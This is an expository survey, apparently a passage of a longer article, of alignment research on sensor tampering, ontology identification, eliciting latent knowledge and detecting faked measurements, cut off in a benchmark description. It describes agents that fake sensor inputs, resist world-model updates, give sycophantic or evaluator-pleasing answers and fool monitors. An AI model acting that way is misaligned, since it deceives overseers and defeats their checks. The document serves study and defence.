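The game changes the utility function, but a new world model can have the same effect even when the reward function is fixed. If the agent can block the change, an agent that takes the change into account gains 9 points by blocking it, because it can then choose A twice. An agent that ignores the change expects 10 points either way, so it has no reason to block it.

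Everitt and colleagues reach the same two conclusions from their diagrams. If an agent plans around changes to its model, the diagram has a path from its present action through the later model and the later action to the reward, so the agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its world model. An agent that plans as though its current model will determine all its future actions has no such path in its diagram, and so has no instrumental goal to influence the model. The designer must also make this second agent assume that its later selves will not use their models as evidence about the world.

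The first agent is a problem for designers who want to keep training the world model, because it could resist an update that would improve its predictions unless the designers changed the reward function to match. The second agent accepts updates, but it won't protect its model from accidental damage, and it may start plans that it will later abandon. Earlier analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite suggest that the learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results. Some variants of SARSA, a method that learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may take changes into account, while Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at the next step, may ignore them.

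A designer could also mistakenly build an agent that scores each future with the model it will have by then. This agent is the counterpart of the hedonistic chess player, and it would score highest by adopting a model that represents every room as clean. For this reason, the 2019 version of the paper calls it essential that the agent use its current beliefs about the future.

The same reasoning covers a robot that tapes its lens and then deletes its memory of doing so. Afterwards it would see a clean image and raise its belief that the room is clean to 0.80. But when deciding whether to do this, the robot knows about both the tape and the deletion, and still gives a probability of 0.3 that the room is clean. In the diagram for this case, the robot's memory affects its reward only through its own later actions, so it can gain only by making its memory more informative. A robot trained to maximize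 the reward computed from its later beliefs would lack this protection.

### When the model affects the world

Both conclusions about the world model require a fixed reward function and a private model. Everitt and colleagues call a model private if it and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions.

People could easily break the privacy condition. Suppose a screen in the office shows the robot's belief about the room, and a cleaner comes whenever it shows "dirty". The robot could alter its model so that the screen always showed "dirty", and the cleaner would come every day. According to the robot's current model, the room would really be cleaner, so even the agent that ignores future changes would gain. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

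The condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, which requires someone to be able to interpret the agent's beliefs in order to reward the right ones. People who can interpret those beliefs will probably also act on what they learn.

A deeper difficulty is that the computer running the model is part of the world. The theory behind AIXI leaves this out. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to overwrite their mind. They study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses the same set of programs to predict its actions and its observations.

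This change can damage the agent's ability to learn. In the simplest environment Wyeth and Hutter consider, the agent receives only a reward of 0 or 1, which always equals its last action. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards falls to zero. A standard way of rescaling the probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. An adversary would choose the harmful sequence, but joint AIXI might never do so, so the result does not show that the agent would fail in practice.

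Another version deals with the problem by giving the agent and its environment access to the same special oracle. This lets the agent model things as complex as itself, but still assumes unlimited computing power. In work after their delusion box paper, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring treat the agent as just some of the bits in the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach captures every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

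A designer drawing these diagrams therefore can't leave out an arrow from the model to the world just because the model is supposed to be internal. Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings won't fully satisfy their assumptions, and they recommend judging each case separately. The diagrams also assume that the agent can't influence how its time steps are counted. In the 2019 version's example, an agent with this influence might speed up the steps while its reward was high and slow them down while it was low, even if its beliefs about every state were correct throughout.

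### Interpreting the belief state

Suppose the model is private, the agent ignores future changes to it, and the reward function is fixed. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards then solve the problem of falsified input only if the reward function can accurately determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent may gain by entering belief states that the reward function scores incorrectly.

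The belief state contains no more information than the history it summarizes, so a designer could in principle write any belief-based reward as a history-based one. The benefit of using beliefs is that the agent has already done part of the interpretation. A robot needs to know when its lens is covered to find its way around, so a good planner's belief state will include this fact. The designer then doesn't have to list tape, painted screens and every other way of fooling a camera. The belief state is also shorter than the history and contains everything the agent uses to plan.

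Computing rewards from the agent's beliefs cannot supply evidence that the agent's history lacks. In the gridworld, the agent starts with a clear view and can remove the fakes later. The real positions of the diamonds therefore affect what it may see in the future, so training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent those positions. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything the agent could see, a model could predict every observation without tracking the real diamonds.

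Even a belief state that represents the room correctly may be hard to interpret. It might be the internal state of a neural network, which is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Suppose a designer trains a reward function on such lists, using examples from clean and dirty rooms while the lens is uncovered. In those examples, a belief that the room is clean nearly always comes with an expectation of seeing a clean image, so the reward function could learn to respond to the expectation. If it does, the robot receives full reward after taping its lens, because it is certain that the next image will look clean, even though it assigns a probability of only 0.3 to the room being clean. This is the same mistake as scoring $o$ instead of $s$ in Hibbard's second world. It is a particular risk for trained planners, because nobody designed their internal states to be interpreted.

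Everitt and colleagues argue that if an agent leaves its model alone, the relationship between states and belief states stays stable, which makes the belief states interpretable "at least in principle". Ordinary learning can still change how the model represents things, so in the 2019 version they propose training the reward function alongside the model so that they change together. They also warn that the agent's model will probably have no clear boundary between the condition of its sensors and the rest of the world. The reward function would have to respond to the agent's beliefs about real diamonds and ignore its beliefs about fake ones.

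## Finding the goal variable inside a learned model

If a robot can predict what its camera will show both with and without tape over the lens, its world model contains something that amounts to "the floor is clean" and something that amounts to "the image will show a clean floor". The model uses both to make its predictions, so their accuracy doesn't indicate which one the designer wants to score.

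The camera image is much easier to find in a model than the goal variable. Yudkowsky uses AIXI to explain why in *Ontology identification*. Every program AIXI considers must output predictions in the camera's format, so a designer knows what those outputs mean. A program that predicts well may also contain a detailed model of the world, but the designer doesn't know that model's format or how to find the number of diamonds in it. The program might even predict the camera by simulating another universe whose inhabitants do the predicting. A utility function would then have to locate those inhabitants and identify which of their concepts resembles a diamond.

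Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the same mismatch in a smaller task, putting one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room and a reward when a person presses a button, but the designer wants the apricot on the plate. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) list the problem as "generalizable environmental goals", one of eight research areas in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A specification like the one Hibbard proposed needs a matching procedure that picks the plate rather than the video.

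### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, traces part of the difficulty to the people whose goals the agent is supposed to serve, because they care about what is happening in the world but rank worlds by what they can see. To learn what someone values, an AI might show them pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. If a genocide is taking place in one of these worlds but the pictures do not show it, the person will rank that world about level with a similar one that has no genocide, despite preferring the world without it.

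Wentworth argues that people mostly value latent variables, which are quantities in their own models of the world that they infer rather than observe. He lists several obstacles to specifying such a variable for an AI. The variable may have no counterpart in the AI's model, or none in the physical world. The person may never have estimated it, as when someone wants strangers to be well without having considered how any particular stranger is doing. The person's observations may also not be enough to determine it.

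*The pointers problem distilled* gives depression as an example of a variable that an AI might lack. The word groups symptoms together and helps people predict someone's mood and decide how to help, but an AI might predict each symptom by some other route. Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, says such cases are ambiguous because a latent variable can be a convenient tool for prediction or can express a belief that something exists. If the depression variable is only a tool, a better predictor could replace it. People who care about the condition itself would object however well the replacement predicted.

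Demski treats Goodhart's law as the background to the problem, meaning that an approximate match to what people value is almost never good enough once an agent optimizes it hard. He distinguishes this from the "siren worlds" problem, in which an agent uses a perfect model of human judgment to choose options that look good to people but may not be. The hidden genocide example has the same problem, except that here the agent has a reason to look for such cases.

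Readers of Wentworth's post disagreed about how much the problem covers. One objected that his obstacles are quite different from the problem of designing a feedback signal that points to a concept the AI is known to have. A cleaning robot probably represents the floor, so its designer mainly has to make the score depend on that variable and not on the image. With a goal such as human happiness, the designer may face both Wentworth's obstacles and the problem of designing the signal.

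Another reader argued against imposing a translation from outside, because the right way to carry a value into a new model depends on what the person wants. Suppose a man wants his grandmother's ghost to be at peace and then learns that there are no ghosts. He might drop the wish, or he might decide that he really cared about how people remember her, and no rule for matching variables by their predictive role can determine which is right for him.

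### Diamonds and unfamiliar physics

In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems free of human vagueness because a diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. He gives the agent unlimited computing power and asks whether anyone could then write the program.

One attempt restricts AIXI to programs that simulate classical atoms in a known format. If the format labels carbon atoms with the number 6, the utility function can measure diamond by counting the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. The designer can read this model, but the universe does not consist of classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can still consider is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent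 then tries to increase the number of diamonds outside this imagined computer, because its utility function counts only diamonds made of classical atoms and assigns no value to those made of protons and neutrons. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious how such an agent would behave.

He calls the missing step utility rebinding. For example, after learning nuclear physics, the agent should reinterpret "carbon atom" as a nucleus with six protons. He expects the problem to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because a learning system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

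He suggests restricting the agent to explanations in a language that designers can search, such as causal models. They could then describe the structure of a diamond and rerun the search whenever the model changes. Alternatively, they could define diamonds as "the causes of pictures of diamonds". This is an improvement on scoring the picture because it refers to things in the world. But the designers would still have to specify which cause counts, since a picture has many causes, including the light and the lens, and after tampering its cause may be a photograph taped to the camera.

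Yudkowsky accepts that both methods can produce several matches, and would rather have the agent ask its programmers about them than average over them. In Hibbard's second guessing game, an agent that averaged over two readings of its specification used the delusion box once it gave the wrong reading a probability above 0.75. Asking would avoid that risk, provided the agent can find its programmers in a model that may no longer represent people in the expected way. *Stable Pointers to Value II* discusses agents that involve people more closely. They choose individual actions a person would approve of, but don't plan to maximize approval overall. Such an agent depends on a learned model of human evaluation, which might be wrong, and it may be less capable than one that plans ahead.

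Some matches also involve a judgment about values. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether its diamonds can include carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Yudkowsky compares this to asking how much a chimpanzee's welfare should matter once people understand minds as made of parts, some of which chimpanzees share.

### Carrying a utility function to a new model

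Yudkowsky writes that nobody has a candidate formula for utility rebinding. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had proposed something close to one, although only for small models with a finite number of hidden states. Programmers write an old model $O_0$ by hand and give each of its states a utility $U$. The agent then finds that a new model $O_1$ is more accurate. The procedure constructs a map $\phi$ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old ones, so that the new state's utility is an average:

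$$U_1(s_1)=\sum_{s_0}\phi(s_0\mid s_1)\,U(s_0)$$

The map has to come from the structure of the two models, regardless of what their states are called. De Blanc also constructs a map from old states back to new ones, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse. He chooses both maps to make each model as good a substitute for the other as possible.

De Blanc uses two comparisons to choose the maps that translate states between the old and new models. The first tests predictions about the effects of actions. The agent translates the new model's state into the old model, applies the old model's transition probabilities and translates the result back, which should give an answer close to the new model's own prediction. The second tests predictions about sensor readings, which should be the same for the translated state as for the original. De Blanc makes both comparisons in both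 directions and chooses the maps that minimize the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The best maps from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle location almost evenly between the two old interior ones. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, which is the desired result.

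A goal elsewhere in the corridor would translate less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four locations, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the second of the five locations and about 0.5 to the middle one. De Blanc notes that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends, but the middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

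The right-hand end is also an easy target because it has its own sensor reading. An agent with an observation-based utility could pursue the same goal with no translation. Sensor tampering is a harder case because the same reading can then come from either a good state or a bad one.

De Blanc does not consider tampering, but his formula can be applied to it. Suppose the old model has two states, clean and dirty, and a camera that is never wrong. The new model adds a state in which the room is dirty and a picture of a clean room covers the lens. If $\phi$ matches this state to "clean" with probability $p$, the old model predicts a clean image with probability $p$, while the new model predicts one with certainty. The mismatch is $-\ln p$, which falls from infinity at $p=0$ to zero at $p=1$. If a clean room has a utility of 1 and a dirty room 0, the new state has a utility of $p$, so minimizing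 the sensor mismatch alone would give the covered-up dirty room full utility. The comparisons of actions might lower $p$, since mopping still changes a room behind a covered lens, but they cannot bring it to zero, because the sensor mismatch would then be infinite.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He also leaves open how to handle continuous models.

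### When training recovers the hidden variables

De Blanc starts from models whose states are already listed. A neural network trained on images has to learn its own description of the state. That description is identifiable if the data determine which learned variable corresponds to which feature of the world. In general the data do not determine this, because many different sets of hidden variables can produce the same images. Proofs of identifiability therefore depend on extra assumptions.

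Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove such a result for a method that never reconstructs an image. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) uses an encoder to turn each observation into a list of numbers, and trains it so that the numbers for one observation predict those for a related one, such as the next video frame. An encoder could make this prediction trivial by outputting the same numbers for every image. LeJEPA prevents this by pushing the distribution of the outputs towards a standard Gaussian, in which each number has variance 1 and is independent of the others.

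Suppose the true hidden state $z$ consists of $d$ variables with the same Gaussian distribution, and changes according to

$$z^{+}=\rho z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Let $h(z)$ be the encoder's output for the observation that $z$ produces. If $h(z)$ has the required Gaussian distribution, its average squared change from one step to the next is at least $2(1-\rho)d$. It reaches this minimum only if $h(z)=Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

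The loss is lowest when the encoder outputs the true variables, because nonlinear functions of them change faster. With a correlation of $\rho=0.9$ between steps, a true variable has an average squared change of $2(1-0.9)=0.2$. Its square, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, has a correlation of $0.9^2=0.81$ and an average squared change of 0.38, so an encoder that outputs squares has a higher loss.

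Klindt and colleagues also show that approximate training gives approximate recovery and that, within the class of worlds they study, the exact guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution, which few features of a real room follow.

For sensor tampering, a more serious restriction is that each observation must reveal the whole hidden state. Otherwise, no encoder could output $Qz$. A camera with a picture taped over it shows the same thing whether the floor is clean or dirty, so no encoder of single images can recover the floor's state. The guarantee therefore fails when a sensor has been tampered with in this way, which is when the designer needs to know which variable the agent is scoring.

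Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) add actions in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*. Their hidden state $z_t$ changes according to $z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t+\xi_t$, where $a_t$ is the action and $\xi_t$ is noise. They prove that, under two conditions, training recovers both the state and the effects of actions, up to one common rotation.

If each direction of the next state is scored from 0 to 1 for predictability, one condition is that the lowest score exceeds the square of the highest. For example, if the highest score is 0.9, the lowest must be above 0.81. Otherwise, a curved function of a highly predictable variable might be more predictable than another variable, and the encoder could learn the function instead of that variable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in experiments recovery worsened gradually as the condition was violated further.

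The other condition is that actions in the training data vary even when the state is the same. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the actions in a given state. Zhang and colleagues construct models whose excess error is $\delta$ on the training distribution and $\delta/\sigma^2$ on a wider range of actions, which is a hundred times larger when $\sigma=0.1$. When $\sigma=0$, the data cannot separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state in which the agent always takes it. In their simulations, such a model predicted the usual actions accurately and others badly, and planning errors fell sharply once the data covered more actions. Likewise, a robot that never taped its lens in training could predict its ordinary days very well and still wrongly predict what would happen if it taped the lens.

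### A cup and a knife

A rotation may sound harmless, but it can make individual variables unreadable. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, describe a household robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. Suppose the true state is (cup, knife), and the model has learned

$$y_1=\frac{\text{cup}+\text{knife}}{\sqrt2},\qquad y_2=\frac{\text{cup}-\text{knife}}{\sqrt2}$$

The designer wants the cup at position 1 and the knife at 0. The table shows what the model contains for four states and how far each is from the encoded target.

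| True state (cup, knife) | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Distance to target (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |

The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give $y_1=0.71$. A designer who mistook $y_1$ for the cup's position and set a goal of 0.71 could get a robot that moved the knife. The distances in the last column match those in the true coordinates because rotation preserves distances. A planner that minimizes distance to a fully specified target will therefore choose the same plan in either set of coordinates. Klindt and colleagues can show that recovery up to a rotation supports optimal planning in this sense.

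However, the target has to include a value for the knife. Someone who wants the cup at 1 and doesn't care about the knife would be satisfied with (1, 1), but (1, 1) scores no better on distance than doing nothing. They want to minimize $(\text{cup}-1)^2$, which depends on only one true variable, so the designer has to know which direction in the learned coordinates represents the cup.

The designer can find that direction from a few labeled examples. If the designer knows that the cup is at 1 when $y=(0.71, 0.71)$ and at 0 when $y=(0.71,-0.71)$, the only linear formula that fits is $0.71y_1+0.71y_2$. With $d$ variables, $d$ suitable examples are enough. Without the theorem, the cup's position could be any curved function of the coordinates, and two examples would barely narrow it down.

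The labels must also distinguish the goal variable from variables that usually accompany it, as they must for a reward function trained on belief states. Let $r$ be 1 when the room is clean and $i$ be 1 when the image shows a clean room, and suppose they agree in every labeled example. Then $0.9r+0.1i$ and $0.1r+0.9i$ both fit the labels perfectly. But if the room is dirty and tape over the lens makes the image show a clean one, the first formula gives a score of 0.1 and the second gives 0.9. Training a model to report the goal variable from human labels does not prevent the two variables from agreeing in every example, which Klindt and colleagues rule out by assuming that the hidden variables are independent.

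A target image also has to distinguish the real scene from a copy taped over the lens. Zhang and colleagues test a planner that encodes a picture of the goal and chooses actions whose predicted result is closest to it. A taped-up copy would satisfy this planner, as it would Hibbard's agent if a photograph were its specification, unless the planner's encoding also represented the lens.

Even distance is reliable only because LeJEPA fixes the scale of its coordinates. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that two models can predict equally well but differ in which of two goals is closer. Suppose the robot starts at (0, 0), with one goal at (1, 0) and another at (0, 2). Tripling the first coordinate, and adjusting the transition model to match, moves the first goal to (3, 0), so it is now farther than the second, but no prediction changes. To fix this, the paper trains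 a separate component to estimate how long it takes to reach a goal.

### Separating the mixed variables

Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so the distribution of the learned coordinates can't show which rotation to undo. Zheng and colleagues instead look at which parts of the observation each variable affects. Suppose the cup affects pixels 1 and 2 and the knife affects pixels 3 and 4. The separate cup and knife variables have four links to pixels in total, while the mixtures $y_1$ and $y_2$ have eight, because each affects all four pixels. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links, which here separates the cup from the knife.

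They prove that this recovers every variable, apart from the order and the signs, if three conditions hold. The encoder must already have recovered the state up to a rotation. No two variables may affect exactly the same set of observed quantities. The effects of different variables on an observed quantity must not cancel out in a fixed combination. A count of links is difficult to optimize directly, so in practice DSReg estimates from nearby examples how observations change with each coordinate and minimizes the total size of these effects.

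On encoders trained from pixels, DSReg did about as well as a reference method that used the true labels to choose the rotation. It also improved results on all six tests of tasks that use a few variables at a time, including image editing, control and detecting surprising events. All the benchmarks were simulated or rendered, and the authors have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

The condition about distinct effects allows one variable to affect all the pixels that another affects, and more. For example, dirt changes the part of the image that shows the floor, while a change in the camera's brightness changes every pixel, and DSReg can separate the two. It cannot separate a real diamond from a fake one if both affect exactly the same pixels. When two variables had identical effects in the experiments, DSReg recovered the pair but left the two mixed together. A good forgery is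 therefore a hard case for this method too. Even when the variables are separated, a designer still has to find out what each one represents.

A designer may not need to recover every variable. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) says a good model should recover all information about the state, so that it can serve any task defined in that state space. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) argues that recovering only the task-relevant variables requires weaker assumptions and still supports planning. It warns that relevant variables may otherwise stay entangled with irrelevant ones.

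*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) has a theorem of this more limited kind. It divides the hidden state into a block for the task and a block for everything else, and recovers the task block up to an affine map (a linear mixture plus a constant). The learned model must match the true joint distribution of successive image encodings, and past and future encodings must carry enough information about the present state. Different states must also produce different distributions of encodings, which again excludes two states that look the same to the camera. Finally, training must successfully align the chosen block. This alignment singles out the task's variables, so the theorem is useful only if the designer chooses the block correctly.

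### What an agent's behavior reveals

Another approach infers the world model from what the agent does, without examining the network's internals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals.

Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot might try to mop a dirty floor ten times, aiming to succeed either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, with its first action showing its choice. If mopping works with probability 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32 and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. A competent robot therefore chooses "more than $k$" when $k=7$ and "at most $k$" when $k=8$, and this switch reveals a success rate of about 0.8.

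Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent can pursue goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error in the extracted probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.8$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0$, this is about 0.06. For an event with probability 0.001, it is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. A capable agent might therefore know nothing about a rare camera fault. The theorem also does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that the behavior of such agents need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

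They tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The extracted model describes the environment in terms of states that the experimenter has already named. The robot in the example has to understand "the floor is clean" as part of its instructions before anyone can learn what it expects from mopping. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state, so the image never differs from the floor. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and see only part of the state, but the goals still refer to a given list of states. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops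 the assumption that the agent receives an explicit label for its task or environment. The agent's knowledge of the world must then be in its memory, and an experimenter can no longer extract it by changing the label.

Richens and colleagues say that they recover the environment's true dynamics to within some error, not the model the agent uses to choose its actions. The same algorithm would return the agent's own model if we assumed that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. Even then, the result would be a table of probabilities over states the experimenter defined, and agents with very different internal concepts could produce the same table.

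Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks whose variables an extracted model uses, and whether two models that make identical predictions must have concepts that translate into each other. He cites Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which such a translation must exist. A translation would deal with one obstacle in the pointers problem, that a variable may have no counterpart in the AI's model. It would not show whether the goal variable is the floor or the image, since both could have counterparts.

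The extraction methods also require the experimenter to know the agent's goal. Levine points out that behavior alone cannot reveal both the goal and the model, because many pairs of the two produce the same actions. A robot that tapes a picture over its lens may want a clean image and understand tape perfectly, or it may want a clean floor and believe that tape cleans floors. The robot needs a different utility function in the first case and a better model in the second.

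## Teaching the goal variable through human feedback

A designer who cannot find the goal variable in a learned model might train the model to report it. People ask questions such as "Is the floor clean?" and rate the answers, and training adjusts the model until its answers get high ratings. The designer then doesn't need to know which internal numbers represent the floor. But training can also produce a model that gives whatever answers people will accept, and these may differ from the world state it has modeled when that state includes information the people lack.

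### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Cameras monitor a diamond in a vault. An AI system receives a plan for operating the vault and predicts very accurately what the cameras will show. Under one plan, the door locks and the diamond stays. Under another, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video is the same for both, so people who see only the video can't tell the plans apart. The AI can, if it predicts the video by working out what the thief does. Its knowledge about the diamond is latent, meaning the AI uses it internally but does not output it.

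To get at this knowledge, the designers train a reporter, an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about the vault. They can grade its answers only when they think they know the truth. This training could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the AI believes, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

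| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the cameras work | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it and the cameras work | no | no |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | no | yes |

The reporters disagree only when the cameras mislead people. If training includes no such cases, both reporters get perfect scores. If training includes them and the people labeling them rely on the video, the human simulator scores higher.

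*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that reward leaves the same ambiguity about whether the goal is to do the intended task or to get the reward sent.

### What marking answers can guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem precisely with causal influence diagrams. For the vault, such a diagram could have these arrows:

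- plan → diamond
- plan → image (by tampering with the camera)
- diamond → image
- plan → answer (the AI knows the plan when it answers)
- image → evaluator's opinion
- evaluator's opinion → mark
- answer → mark

The AI's decision is its answer, and its utility is the mark it receives. The evaluator observes the image but the diamond is latent, so for a given image, answering "yes" earns the same mark whether or not the diamond is there.

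An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it matches what the AI believes. An AI that mistakenly believes the diamond is safe can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues ask for honesty because an AI cannot report facts it does not know. An evaluator who always knew the truth would encourage honesty without examining the AI's beliefs. For example, an AI that is 90% sure the diamond is there expects "yes" to earn a good mark nine times in ten and "no" once in ten.

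Real evaluators make mistakes, and the consequences depend on when they make them. The results below concern robustly capable agents, which stay competent at their learned goal when conditions change. An evaluation simulator, such as ARC's human simulator, is an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would mark correct instead of the answer it believes.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator. Suppose a picture in front of the lens fools the evaluator in 20 of 1,000 training cases. An honest agent with accurate beliefs earns 980 good marks, and an evaluation simulator earns 1,000. Honesty therefore no longer earns the most good marks in training for an agent that can predict the mistakes.

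Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator presses the wrong button one time in twenty, the honest answer still earns a good mark 95% of the time. The agent can't predict when the evaluator will make a mistake, so no other answer would do better.

If the evaluator is always right during training and would err only in other cases, dishonesty is possible but not guaranteed. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator could give identical answers in every training case. A strategy that responds only to those answers cannot distinguish the two agents, so it cannot rule out producing the simulator. Producing the simulator would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designers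 did not intend.

The designers could stage some thefts themselves, so they know the diamond is gone even though the video looks normal. Training on these cases would eliminate the crudest simulators. But it would not eliminate one that predicts the answers of a person who knows about the staged thefts. That simulator would still answer "yes" after a theft that nobody had staged or noticed.

The impossibility result does not establish how likely training is to produce a simulator. A training strategy can also avoid the result by treating some robustly capable agents differently from others, for example by inspecting how an agent arrives at its answers or by having a built-in preference that happens to favor honest agents. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) review evidence in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first, which would help if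 reporting a belief is simpler than simulating an evaluator. But they also point out that "agree with the user" is a simple rule that often earns high ratings.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the human and the AI describe the world with the same variables. In practice their concepts may not match, so the AI might have no variable for "diamond" to report. The assumption makes honesty easier to define and achieve, so an impossibility result proved under it is stronger. For the same reason, a training strategy that the theorem does not rule out might still fail with a real network.

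### Telling the model who is marking

Harris and colleagues try to use flawed ratings by describing the evaluator in each training prompt. The model can then learn how its answers should vary with the evaluator's quality. After training, the designers tell it that an ideal evaluator is judging its answers.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting a wrong answer earned $s$ points, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. Labels gave the model the value of $s$ during training. The researchers then tested it with a label of 0, which was not used in training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Accuracy rose from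 51.5% to 73.8%. Only six of nine training runs produced models that used the labels well. The other three models stayed sycophantic, meaning they kept agreeing with the user.

Training gave the comparison model little incentive for honesty. If $s$ is equally likely to take any value in its range, it averages 1, so accepting a wrong answer earns as much on average as rejecting it. The labels reveal when $s$ is below 1 and honesty earns more. The model given these labels was therefore trained with many identifiable evaluators who rewarded honesty, and had to extend the pattern only from $s = 0.5$ to $s = 0$. In the vault, the same picture might fool every available evaluator, and then no label in training would be paired with a correct mark.

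### Checking why the diamond appears on camera

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* ("eliciting latent knowledge"), a follow-up to the vault report, proposes examining how the model reaches its prediction. Designers collect cases in which they are sure nobody tampered with the cameras, and find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on screen. In a new case, they check whether that explanation still holds. If it doesn't, they treat the case as a mechanistic anomaly, meaning that the model makes the same prediction for a different reason.

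Normally, the image of the diamond stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would count as an anomaly, because the original atoms did not stay in place. The designers need only cases in which the diamond's presence explains the image, and never have to tell the model what a diamond is.

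ARC acknowledges that it lacks an adequate definition of "explanation", and thinks that finding explanations for large networks may be impossible. A detector could also confuse harmless novelty with tampering. If a guard saves the diamond with a device that never appeared in the trusted cases, the diamond is on camera for a new reason, as it would be if a thief had faked the video. A strict detector would raise an alarm, but a more lenient one might miss a clever theft.

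The method could be useful even if these questions remain unsettled, provided a model represents tampering differently enough. ARC suggests testing this in a small gridworld where cameras report the color of whatever is in front of them and a pressure plate reports weight. ARC expects ordinary training to produce an honest reporter there, because it sees little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn. Success would be good evidence for the method only if the method did not rely on the honest reporter being this easy to learn.

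### A benchmark for tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets for testing whether a detector can tell a good outcome from faked measurements. The accompanying post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, explains the dataset based on the vault. Each example is a short Python program that starts with a diamond in a list called `vault`. One part of the program protects the diamond, and another may steal it. Three measurements then check the list's contents for a diamond's shine, a diamond's hardness and the word "Diamond".

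In one faked example, the thief replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. The program also redefines the shine test to always return the right value and the text function to always print "Diamond". All three measurements are positive, although the diamond is gone.

A language model first learns to predict the measurements from the program. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector of tampering, using two sets of examples:

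- The trusted set has 5,000 examples with correct labels and no tampering. Half of them still have the diamond at the end.
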